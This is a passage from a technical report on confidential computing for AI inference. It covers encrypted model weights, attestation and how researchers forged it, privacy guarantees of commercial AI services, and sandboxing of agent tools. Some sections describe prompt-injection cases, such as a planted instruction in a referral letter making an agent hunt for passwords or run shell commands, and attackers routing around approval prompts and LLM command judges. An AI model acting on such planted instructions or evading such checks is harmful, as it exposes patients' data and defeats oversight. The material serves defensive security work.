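To keep the operator from using the weights before the checks succeed, the developer can encrypt them and leave the key with a key broker, a service that releases it only to a machine whose evidence has passed. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture for this, built on the open-source project Confidential Containers. The project runs under Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers across many machines. Containers normally share the host's kernel, but here each pod (a group of containers that run together) gets its own confidential VM.

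In the hospital's case, the release would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. It gives the broker the key and a policy that states which measurements are acceptable.

2. The data-centre operator starts the pod. The confidential VM takes control of the GPU and downloads the encrypted weights.

3. A program in the VM called the attestation agent contacts the broker. It collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends both.

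4. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which acts as the verifier. This service checks the measurements against the reference values and can pass the GPU's evidence to a service run by NVIDIA.

5. If both pass, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the key.

6. The broker sends the key into the VM. The inference server decrypts the weights there, and the driver sends them over the encrypted link to the GPU.

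The key to the weights also needs protection in transit. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the VM includes a temporary public key in its evidence, and the broker encrypts the weights' key with it so that the operator can relay the encrypted key without being able to read it.

If the operator has altered the inference server, its measurement will not match in step 4. If the GPU is in ordinary mode, it cannot produce acceptable evidence. In both cases, the operator has only the encrypted weights. However, the broker cannot take back a key after releasing it. If the developer later finds a flaw in the inference server, it can refuse the next key request, but the running VM still has the weights.

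Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud provider's key service the most convenient broker, but an intruder with the developer's administrator account could change its policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE. Running the broker on the developer's own machines avoids this risk, but the developer must build it securely and check the evidence correctly. The broker can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the TEE. According to the paper, the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. The developer can also keep the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

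All of this protects the developer's weights, but the hospital needs its own check before it sends patient records. It could verify the evidence itself and encrypt each prompt with a key that only the approved VM holds. It would still need a reason to trust the VM's software, which the developer may have supplied.

### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA acknowledges that last problem in its *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a version of the architecture built on confidential VMs. The document lists a malicious VM image from the model's developer among the dangers the design does not stop. The list also includes vulnerable inference code, an application that logs its users' data, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) and physical attack.

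For the version with Confidential Containers, NVIDIA also excludes application flaws and an operator who refuses to run the application. Connections between applications are outside the protected boundary, so the hospital's harness and inference server need an encrypted channel between them. They also need to encrypt whatever they store.

### What the protection costs

Forough and colleagues cite a throughput loss of 4% to 8% for GPU TEEs. Chrapek and colleagues measured the same loss when they compared confidential and ordinary H100 machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues had earlier found a loss of less than 7% for most queries. Measurements from 2026 vary much more widely.

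| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, unpatched serving software | 34% to 39% |
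| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, same workload | 2.8% to 3.6% |

The middle rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as shares of the confidential machine's throughput. The table gives the losses as shares of ordinary throughput, to match the other rows. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

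Asad and Grunseid trace most of the cost on a single GPU to communication with the processor. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. One model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, so throughput fell by a third. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them together, which reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test. Unpatched software also made the GPU wait while the processor read back each new token, which accounts for the losses of 34% to 39%.

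Poorly tuned software may also explain part of what Wang and colleagues found, but they did not trace the causes of the loss. They advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in low figures, but they describe their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

Agents may lose more throughput than the best figures show, because they often send the model a long conversation and get back only a short tool request. With 1,024 tokens of input on eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when each answer was 256 tokens long, but about 3% when each was 2,048 tokens long. The loss may also depend on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. With 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% in a setup where pairs of GPUs shared part of each calculation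 and exchanged the results. Qwen3.5-397B lost 1.9% in a setup that avoided this exchange. The models differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Loading the weights takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes, so copying it to the GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3.

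## How hardware attestation has been forged and what chip makers exclude

Attestation is reliable only if the signing key has never left a genuine processor and the processor reports its state accurately. Researchers have broken both conditions by copying signing keys out of fully updated Intel servers and making genuine AMD processors sign false measurements. A firmware update can often correct a processor that misreports its state, but it can't make a stolen key secret again.

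### Stealing the key from memory

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a key theft that the researchers first disclosed in October 2025. They fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and the motherboard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system to steer the right data through the monitored module.

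The recordings were useful because TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Suppose a memory location holds a test result, encrypted as 7F for "negative" and C2 for "positive". Someone who learns what one 7F meant can read every later result at that location without the encryption key.

A signing key can leak in a similar way. To produce a signature, a program looks up entries in a small table, and a secret number determines which ones. An observer who recognises the encrypted entries can work out the secret number and then the key, and Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to do this.

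The key the researchers took certifies all the attestation keys on an Intel server, both for TDX and for SGX, Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel's checks rated the server "UpToDate", the highest status. With the key, the researchers could sign any TDX or SGX report on a computer with no TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest level.

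Chuang and colleagues also used the forged Intel evidence to defeat the GPU check, presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection. NVIDIA's own key remained secret. Normally, trustworthy software in the confidential VM would reject a GPU report from another computer, but the forged evidence concealed that there was no confidential VM. A dishonest host could use the same method to get the key to the developer's weights and load them onto an ordinary GPU.

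The group extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't hide the electrical signals between the processor and the memory modules.

### Attacks on other memory

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail and work on DDR4, the generation of memory before DDR5. Like TEE.fail, WireTap records encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", as its inventors put it (The Hacker News, 2025). It makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so the attacker can copy encrypted data from one place to another. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains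 that this allowed the attacker to read and write SGX memory and to falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |

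Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) is the source for the Xeon generations. Buying newer servers was therefore a way out for only a few weeks.

Battering RAM works because the memory encryption lacks integrity protection, which would let the processor detect altered encrypted data, and freshness protection, which would let it detect that an old copy had been put back. A newer attack, DDRop, also relies on missing freshness protection. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, its interposer costs less than $200 and silently drops writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. The attack works on TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's software but only brief physical access to the machine.

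### Making genuine hardware sign a false measurement

The Fabricked attack (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) requires no physical access, but the attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. AMD treats both as untrusted, so the attack falls within SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of adversaries that AMD says SEV-SNP protects against.

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which routes requests to memory. The motherboard's firmware configures part of this routing at startup and should then have it locked. AMD's secure processor writes to memory a table of who may use each block. The hardware checks this table at every access, which keeps the hypervisor from altering a confidential VM.

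In Fabricked, the altered firmware leaves the routing unlocked. When the secure processor writes its table, the hypervisor diverts the writes so that they never reach memory. The secure processor continues as if the writes had succeeded, but the attacker's version of the table is still in place, which lets the attacker write to the protected page that holds a VM's launch measurement. The attacker starts the approved software once, copies its encrypted measurement, then starts altered software and pastes the copy in. The processor signs the approved measurement with its genuine key. The attack worked every time in the paper's tests.

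After a VM has passed attestation, the attacker can also switch on its debugging mode and then read and change its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and in 1,006 trials the attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts or the successful one.

Schlüter and colleagues tested Fabricked on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. They did not try it on a commercial cloud, partly because corrupted firmware might have disabled the machine. An intruder who controlled only the hypervisor would still have to replace the firmware, but large cloud providers often design their own boards and already control the firmware.

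AMD published its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. The summary mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but the table of fixes covers four series of server processors, EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, which go back to the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD had released the fixes in November and December 2025. It rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. The score would be higher if the attacker didn't need administrator privileges, although SEV-SNP is meant to protect against attackers who have them.

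The advisory also gives the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept: 29 for EPYC 7003, 28 for 8004 and 9004, and 5 for 9005. On the 7003 series, the verifier must also check another setting. A hospital whose verifier still uses last year's minimum will accept a server that is vulnerable to Fabricked.

The fix may not solve the whole problem. Schlüter and colleagues found two causes. The secure processor did not check that the routing was locked, and the fabric applied the wrong routing rules to the secure processor's writes. AMD's advisory describes only the missing check. The researchers could not tell whether correcting the routing rules would require a new generation of chips.

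Other attacks used a similar method. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that changes the addresses of the processor's internal devices and makes the secure processor write values the attacker chooses. Mior, an attack from late 2026, can also fake the signed report, according to The Hacker News. AMD lists firmware for it dated August, but planned to give server makers the complete platform update only in December.

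Nobody has published an equivalent attack on Intel's memory routing, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose to study AMD because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published some of its source code. They do cite a Google review of Intel's TDX that considered malicious firmware and found no weakness.

### When an update cannot restore trust

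AMD designed its signing keys so that a server could recover from flawed firmware. Each processor has a secret root seed in its fuses. At startup, read-only code hashes the seed repeatedly and hands the result to the firmware, which derives the signing key from it. Newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes:

seed for version (v − 1) = H(seed for version v)

An attacker who takes over version 10 can compute the seeds for versions 9, 8 and so on, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get the seed for version 11. Once the verifier requires version 11, the stolen seed no longer works.

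The scheme fails if an attacker gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this using only software on an EPYC 7413, a 7003-series processor. They exploited a flaw in the processor's read-only startup code to run their own program on the secure processor. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and used this to recover the seed. With the seed, they could compute the signing key for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. On such a processor, an attacker could also claim version 29 and pass the check that AMD recommends as a defence against Fabricked.

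AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But that flaw is in read-only memory, so AMD cannot remove it from existing chips. The versioned keys were the defence against it, but Shen and Qin showed how to get around them.

The remaining response to a stolen key is revocation, in which the chip maker declares the key's certificate invalid and verifiers stop accepting it, but someone has to notice the theft first. An interposer that only records traffic changes nothing in the server's evidence, so a careful thief could use the key for months. If the chip maker revoked every key that might have leaked, it would cut off all the honest owners of that chip generation. The owner of an EPYC 7003 also cannot simply get a new key after a theft, because the old root seed is still in the fuses.

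### Physical attacks and who owns the building

The chip makers don't dispute that the memory attacks work, but they consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel repeated this position in its announcement on TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, so even a manufacturer that wanted to change it would need new chips.

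AMD does sometimes fix what it excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that let researchers run code on the secure processor. AMD released firmware against it as an extra precaution. AMD's exclusions also extend beyond physical attacks. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a tool that lets a host trace a confidential VM's memory accesses from software, which physical security does not prevent. AMD considers such side channels known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

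How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on where the server is. In a large cloud's data centre, an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras, open a particular server and fit a device without being challenged. An employee could do it, and DDRop shortens the time needed, but the attack is risky and hard to repeat on many machines. These protections would not stop the cloud company itself, which employs the guards. A hospital that rents from the company is therefore trusting it not to attack its own servers physically, even if the sales material says that customers need not trust the operator.

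When a small host owns the machine, the exclusion removes nearly all the protection a customer would be paying for. The host can work on the server undisturbed for as long as necessary, and $1,000 is little compared with the value of a commercial model's weights. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that accept any computer with valid evidence, wherever it is. In one of them, Secret Network, all the validating machines share a master key, so one dishonest owner could expose the whole network's data.

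An attestation key stolen from a small hosting provider can endanger developers who use a large cloud. If a developer's verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor, an attacker who can divert the developer's connection could respond with evidence signed by the stolen key.

### Checking location, encrypting memory better and combining keys

The developer can prevent this by accepting only listed processors that it knows are in a guarded building, which makes a key from any other processor useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or a looser check that the hardware belongs to a recognised cloud, as in Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud. Somebody still has to compile the list honestly and update it when a server moves, and lists exclude honest small hosts. A location check also doesn't show who can enter the building, and a key that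 an employee copies from a listed processor will pass the check from anywhere.

Better memory encryption would address the cause. The processor could store a check value and a counter with each block of memory to detect altered or outdated data, and include the counter in the encryption so that repeated data no longer looked the same. The counters need protection too, which takes up memory and slows every access. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected against replay but supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, too little for a large model's weights. Intel dropped replay protection to reach a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues consider combining the older design's guarantees with the newer capacity an open research problem.

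A developer could also require evidence from several independent roots of trust, such as Intel's key, NVIDIA's key and a TPM that the cloud provider vouches for. To make an attacker defeat all three, each device would need its own way to prove that it is attached to the others. The applications attacked in TEE.fail required both Intel and NVIDIA evidence, but only Intel's key connected the two, so the attacker had to steal only that key. Even if every device could prove its attachment, one person with the server open on a bench could attack all the devices in it.

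### What a valid signature is worth to the hospital

Valid evidence gives substantial assurance against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, provided that the verifier requires current firmware and rejects EPYC 7003 processors, because the intruder would then need a new flaw. Researchers have found several flaws in AMD's design within a year, so the developer should expect to raise its minimum firmware version often and to be exposed for some weeks each time.

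When the attacker is a technician with access to the server room, the evidence is only as reliable as the data centre's physical security, which no measurement covers. The hospital has to rely on contracts, audits and the provider's reputation to judge that security. If the host is a small company or a stranger with a server, the hospital should assume that the host can read the patient records, even if the signature is valid. The developer has even more reason for caution, since one successful theft would permanently end its exclusive control of the weights.

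Someone with a stolen key can forge signatures from another location. A signature protects against this only if the developer has tied it to a listed processor whose own key is still secret. Even a genuine signature does not protect against malicious instructions planted in a referral letter, or against a model that finds its own way around a refusal.

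## What customers of confidential AI services can verify

A hospital can also buy a service in which the provider runs the model in TEEs and supplies the evidence. These providers generally promise that even their own staff cannot read a customer's data, but customers can check much more of this promise with some services than with others. A customer needs to know who compares the evidence with the reference values, whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild the measured software, and whether the evidence covers the GPU. The customer also needs to know whether the encrypted connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence, and whether the provider's staff can log in to that machine.

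Access to a system's software matters even when the system supports attestation. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that attestation alone gives users too little reason to trust a system unless they build and install all its software themselves on hardware they can review.

### How an Apple device decides where to send a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. The model can't work on an encrypted request, so the user's device encrypts each request for particular servers that it has checked first:

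1. The device contacts the service through another company's relay, which hides the device's network address. It presents a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.

2. A load balancer, a program that spreads requests over many servers, offers the device a small group of servers. It learns which model the request needs but cannot read the request.

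3. The device checks each server's certificate and compares the measurements in its evidence with a public log of Apple's software releases.

4. The device encrypts the request's key only for the servers that pass. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The device sends data only to servers running software listed in the log, and Apple cannot remove an entry without detection, so Apple could not secretly run a special version to spy on one user. The relay and the anonymous credential make it hard to single out a user, so an intruder who had taken over one server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

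Apple promises to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days, so a device may send data to a new release before any outsider has examined it. The log would still preserve proof of a malicious release, but outsiders might not discover the problem until after the damage was done.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. But it has published the source code of only some components, under a restricted licence. Researchers therefore cannot rebuild a whole release and have to do the slow work of studying much of it as compiled code.

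The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to type commands from another machine. Data in a TEE is unencrypted for the software that processes it, so an administrator with a shell could read it despite the memory encryption. Apple also left out debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and a server can send out only predefined logs and statistics. Each server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. This makes it harder for an attacker to change the software after the hardware has measured it.

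Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes skilled attackers with physical access in its threat model. It takes detailed images of the server's components during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process.

Even so, users depend on Apple at every step. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, and writes both the server software and the program on the user's device that checks it. Researchers can read the checking program's source, but users cannot choose a different one.

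### Apple's service on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers there combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Titan, Google's own security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwell models.

Apple's use of Google machines brings in a type of hardware whose signing keys researchers have stolen. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in its fleet. If devices enforce the ledger, keys stolen from other servers should be useless. Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple doesn't explain in its announcement how these roots are tied together, which was the weak point that TEE.fail exploited.

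Apple launched the extension before all its protections were in place and planned to add the rest during a summer preview. It also promised to publish the binaries (compiled programs) and to give researchers access to live servers.

### Who checks the evidence

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for personal devices. Its front-end servers run in AMD TEEs, and its models run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. But in the version the paper describes, Google itself checked the evidence.

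*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group at Google's request, explains how a phone checked Google's servers. The phone's software contained a Google public key. A Google key service held the matching private key and used it only for servers with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's evidence. The phone could therefore confirm that Google had approved the server, but it didn't compare the server's measurements with a public log.

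Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against dishonest employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable, since Google designs the TPU and could build a hidden channel into it. Their argument is convincing for the chip but less so for the software, because Google could also have Borg Prime approve a modified front-end server, which would be much easier than altering a chip. A phone that checked a public log itself would refuse to connect to that server unless Google had listed it in the log.

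Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that devices will be able to verify the server's software before sending it personal data. Google has also published a tamper-proof record of that software and the results of a new audit.

Google DeepMind's announcement *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) also covers memory that lasts between sessions. Private AI Compute previously erased everything when a task ended. Google plans to encrypt the stored memory and keep the keys only on the user's devices. The memory would be decrypted briefly in a TEE when the model needs it, so a compromised TEE could expose part of a user's history as well as the current request.

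Cohere, which sells language models to organisations, offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements, depending on the processor. On AMD servers, a Cohere proxy on the customer's computers sends the server a nonce and checks the evidence itself, except that it relies on NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU. On Intel servers, Intel checks the evidence and issues a token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy verifies.

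The AMD arrangement gives a hospital more control because the result includes the firmware's security version, which the hospital can compare with AMD's current minimum. On Intel servers, the hospital relies on Intel both to make the processor and to check the processor's evidence. Intel offers proof that its verification service runs unmodified code, but that proof depends on SGX, the older TEE whose signing keys researchers have also extracted.

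Both arrangements guard against relayed evidence, because the proxy encrypts requests with a public key that the evidence contains.

A hospital could instead rent a confidential VM from a large cloud company and install its own software. Google Cloud offers such machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* states that the TEEs help isolate customers' work from Google's administrators. If Google also checked the evidence, the hospital would have to trust Google both to run the machine and to verify it. In April 2025, Intel introduced a private preview of its own verification service for Google's Confidential Spaces product, so that a customer could have a company other than Google check the evidence. Microsoft's Azure relies on a virtual TPM for its SEV-SNP machines, so a verifier must examine that TPM's evidence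 as well as AMD's.

### Whether outsiders can rebuild the software

Cohere makes the strongest promise here, saying that its VM image and inference software are open source and reproducible, so an independent auditor can rebuild them and compare the measurements with Cohere's published policy. On AMD servers, the customer's proxy accepts a new policy only if it has a valid signature from Sigstore, a public system for signing software releases and recording them in a log. But Cohere's *Security Model* says that some firmware from the chip maker and the cloud provider is closed. Attestation can identify its version, but customers can't inspect it.

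Customers could verify much less about Google's 2025 version. Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google, and auditors it gave access to its internal systems, could verify whether anyone had compromised the components. The researchers also could not tell whether the log covered every configuration file that affected security.

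A small provider can also use a public log. Tinfoil (2025) has an independent GitHub service build its software and records the result in Sigstore. A checking program in the customer's browser or application then compares the log entry with the server's evidence. Tinfoil says the log is meant to stop the company itself from tampering with the code it ships. The customer still needs a trustworthy copy of the checking program, because a provider that sends a new copy each time the customer opens a web page could send one that skips the check.

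### Access for the provider's staff

Google says nobody can open a shell on Private AI Compute's servers. Anderson and colleagues examined the rules for administrators and found them appropriate. Google has looser rules for repairs, but says they apply only to a fresh installation and give no access to data while the service is running. The reviewers did not test how Google enforced this.

The review also examined less direct ways for staff to see user data. Google had switched off core dumps, the copies of memory that a program can leave when it crashes, and demonstrated this over a shared screen. Developers could still read the programs' error messages. Google automatically removes user data from these messages, but it acknowledged that a bug in that process could let some through. The review also covered more than 370 internal services that the servers were allowed to contact. Google's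 team conceded that a malicious program could ignore these permissions.

Cohere says its staff cannot read prompts or answers, but it does not say whether the VM has a remote login. A customer could check the published source code for one.

### An audit of Venice

Venice, an AI service that offers many models, has an encrypted option in which several machines handle each request. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program for connecting to it, published the results of his own audit in August 2026. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* explains that the customer's computer encrypts the prompt for a gateway that another company, Phala, runs in an Intel TDX TEE. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it over an encrypted connection to a second machine, the router, which sends it to a GPU server.

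The customer can check the gateway's evidence directly but must rely on the gateway to check the router. This can be safe if the customer knows the gateway's code and that code forwards nothing when a check fails. Bednar found problems with both conditions. The gateway assembled its code at startup, partly from stored files, so the evidence did not contain a hash of exactly what ran. On Venice's route, the system recorded the results of the later checks but continued even if one failed.

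He also found that someone might be able to insert a key for logging in to the gateway with full privileges, and that this would not appear in the evidence. The settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages that could expose parts of failed requests. The measurements did not cover the program that ran the model or the model's weights, so a customer could not confirm which model had answered.

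These are one person's findings, and his post includes no response from Venice. Bednar says that a separate report by Andrew Miller, who runs daily checks of about twenty such services, reached the same general conclusion, that the attestation covers only parts of the system. Bednar still considers attestation considerably better evidence than a provider's promise not to keep logs.

### Where the tool calls run

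The table compares the five services. "Not stated" means that the answer is not in the provider's cited documents or, for Venice, in Bednar's audit. "Not checked" marks points that depend on the cloud company's customer documentation.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Google Cloud confidential GPU machines | Venice's encrypted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
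| Verifier | User's device, running Apple's software | Google in 2025; check by user's device announced in 2026 | Customer's copy of Cohere's proxy (AMD) or Intel (TDX) | Intel for one product, in preview in 2025; otherwise not checked | Customer for the gateway; gateway for the router |
| Published software | Binaries and some source; binaries promised for Google's machines | Hashes in 2025; public software record in 2026 | Source code, except some firmware | Customer chooses its own; cloud's part not checked | Not stated for the whole system |
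| Can outsiders rebuild it? | Not in full | Not stated | Yes, according to Cohere | Depends on customer's software; cloud's part not checked | Not stated |
| GPU or accelerator covered | Yes | Yes, Google's TPU | Yes | Yes, with NVIDIA's confidential mode | Yes, but customer cannot check it directly |
| Connection tied to attested machine | Yes | Tied to a key that Google controls, in 2025 | Yes | Not checked | Only as far as the gateway |
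| Operator login | No remote shell | No shell, according to Google | Not stated | Not checked | Possible, and evidence would not show it |
| Tool calls | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Inside or outside, as customer arranges | Encrypted option cannot carry them in structured form |

The last row matters most for an agent but has the fewest clear answers. Apple lists "agentic tool-use" among the tasks for its new servers but doesn't say where the tools run. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026) reports that the new Siri can search a user's messages, use information from the web and act in other apps. Some of those tools may run on the user's device, but a web search must send at least a query to an outside system.

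Google promises that no user data leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action". Google doesn't explain whether a search the model initiates counts as the user's intent. Cohere's documents cover the request to the model and the model's answer, but not what happens if that answer is a tool call.

Bednar reports that Venice's encrypted option cannot encrypt the separate fields in which a model normally names a tool and its arguments, so his software has to guess the tool request from the model's ordinary text. A coding agent connected this way worked for a few exchanges and then failed. If the hospital's agent were connected this way, a wrong guess could make it look up the wrong patient.

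On a rented confidential VM, the hospital can put the harness and tools inside the attested boundary and have them measured along with the inference server. But if one of those tools is a shell, a planted instruction could make the model run commands inside that boundary, where the record is unencrypted.

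## Isolating a tool from the machine it runs on

Isolation limits what a tool can read, change and call, even when the code it runs is hostile. Suppose the hospital gives its agent a fourth tool, which runs Python programs that the model writes to chart a patient's blood results. A planted instruction in a referral letter could make the model write a program that searches the machine for passwords. In an isolated tool, the program would still run, but it could read only a small working folder that contains no passwords.

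### Approval and filtering

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions. NVIDIA's AI Red Team tests AI systems by attacking them. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls user approval the most common way to manage the risk, but warns that users get into the habit of approving without looking. For example, a doctor who has approved forty charts is unlikely to study the program behind the next one.

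A filter inspects the model's requests before the harness carries them out, but a permitted program can then start others that the filter doesn't inspect. According to NVIDIA, attackers often use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Some developers have a second language model judge each command. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of tests, explains that these models tend to accept commands that install packages or run tests, because ordinary programming needs them. An attacker who supplies input to those commands can make them run anything.

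Isolation doesn't depend on anyone recognising bad code in advance. The agent's own model may refuse to write harmful code, but not reliably. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 4,000 cases in which agents rejected risky operations on the machine more readily than code with subtle faults.

### Rules on a single process

To open a file or network connection, a program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. Linux has several features that restrict what a process (a running program) can get this way. Namespaces give the process its own view of the machine, which can leave out other programs' files and network connections. Seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. Landlock limits the folders a process can use and the network ports it can connect to.

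*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for commands that agents run, which combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule that the user can set in advance. A supervising program outside the sandbox decides the rest, such as whether a process may contact a particular address, and refuses any request it can't check safely. Sandlock gave the intended result in all ten of the paper's tests and added about 5 milliseconds to start-up.

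The tool still runs on the host's kernel, and a flaw in any part of the kernel that the tool can reach may give an attacker full control of the machine. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws. For hostile code on a machine that several customers share, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### Containers and gVisor

A container combines namespaces with its own set of files and limits on memory and processor time. Because it shares the host's kernel, it has the same weakness as a process sandbox. Even without a kernel flaw, hostile code may get out if an administrator gives the container extra privileges or lets it write to the host's folders.

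Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry runs as an ordinary program and is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, Sentry handles the tool's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who took over Sentry would usually need another flaw, in one of those host calls, to control the machine.

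*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine, because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also doesn't implement some system calls, so some programs don't work in it.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's agents running on gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files took about 20% to 40% longer, but the agents seldom had to wait for files.

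### MicroVMs

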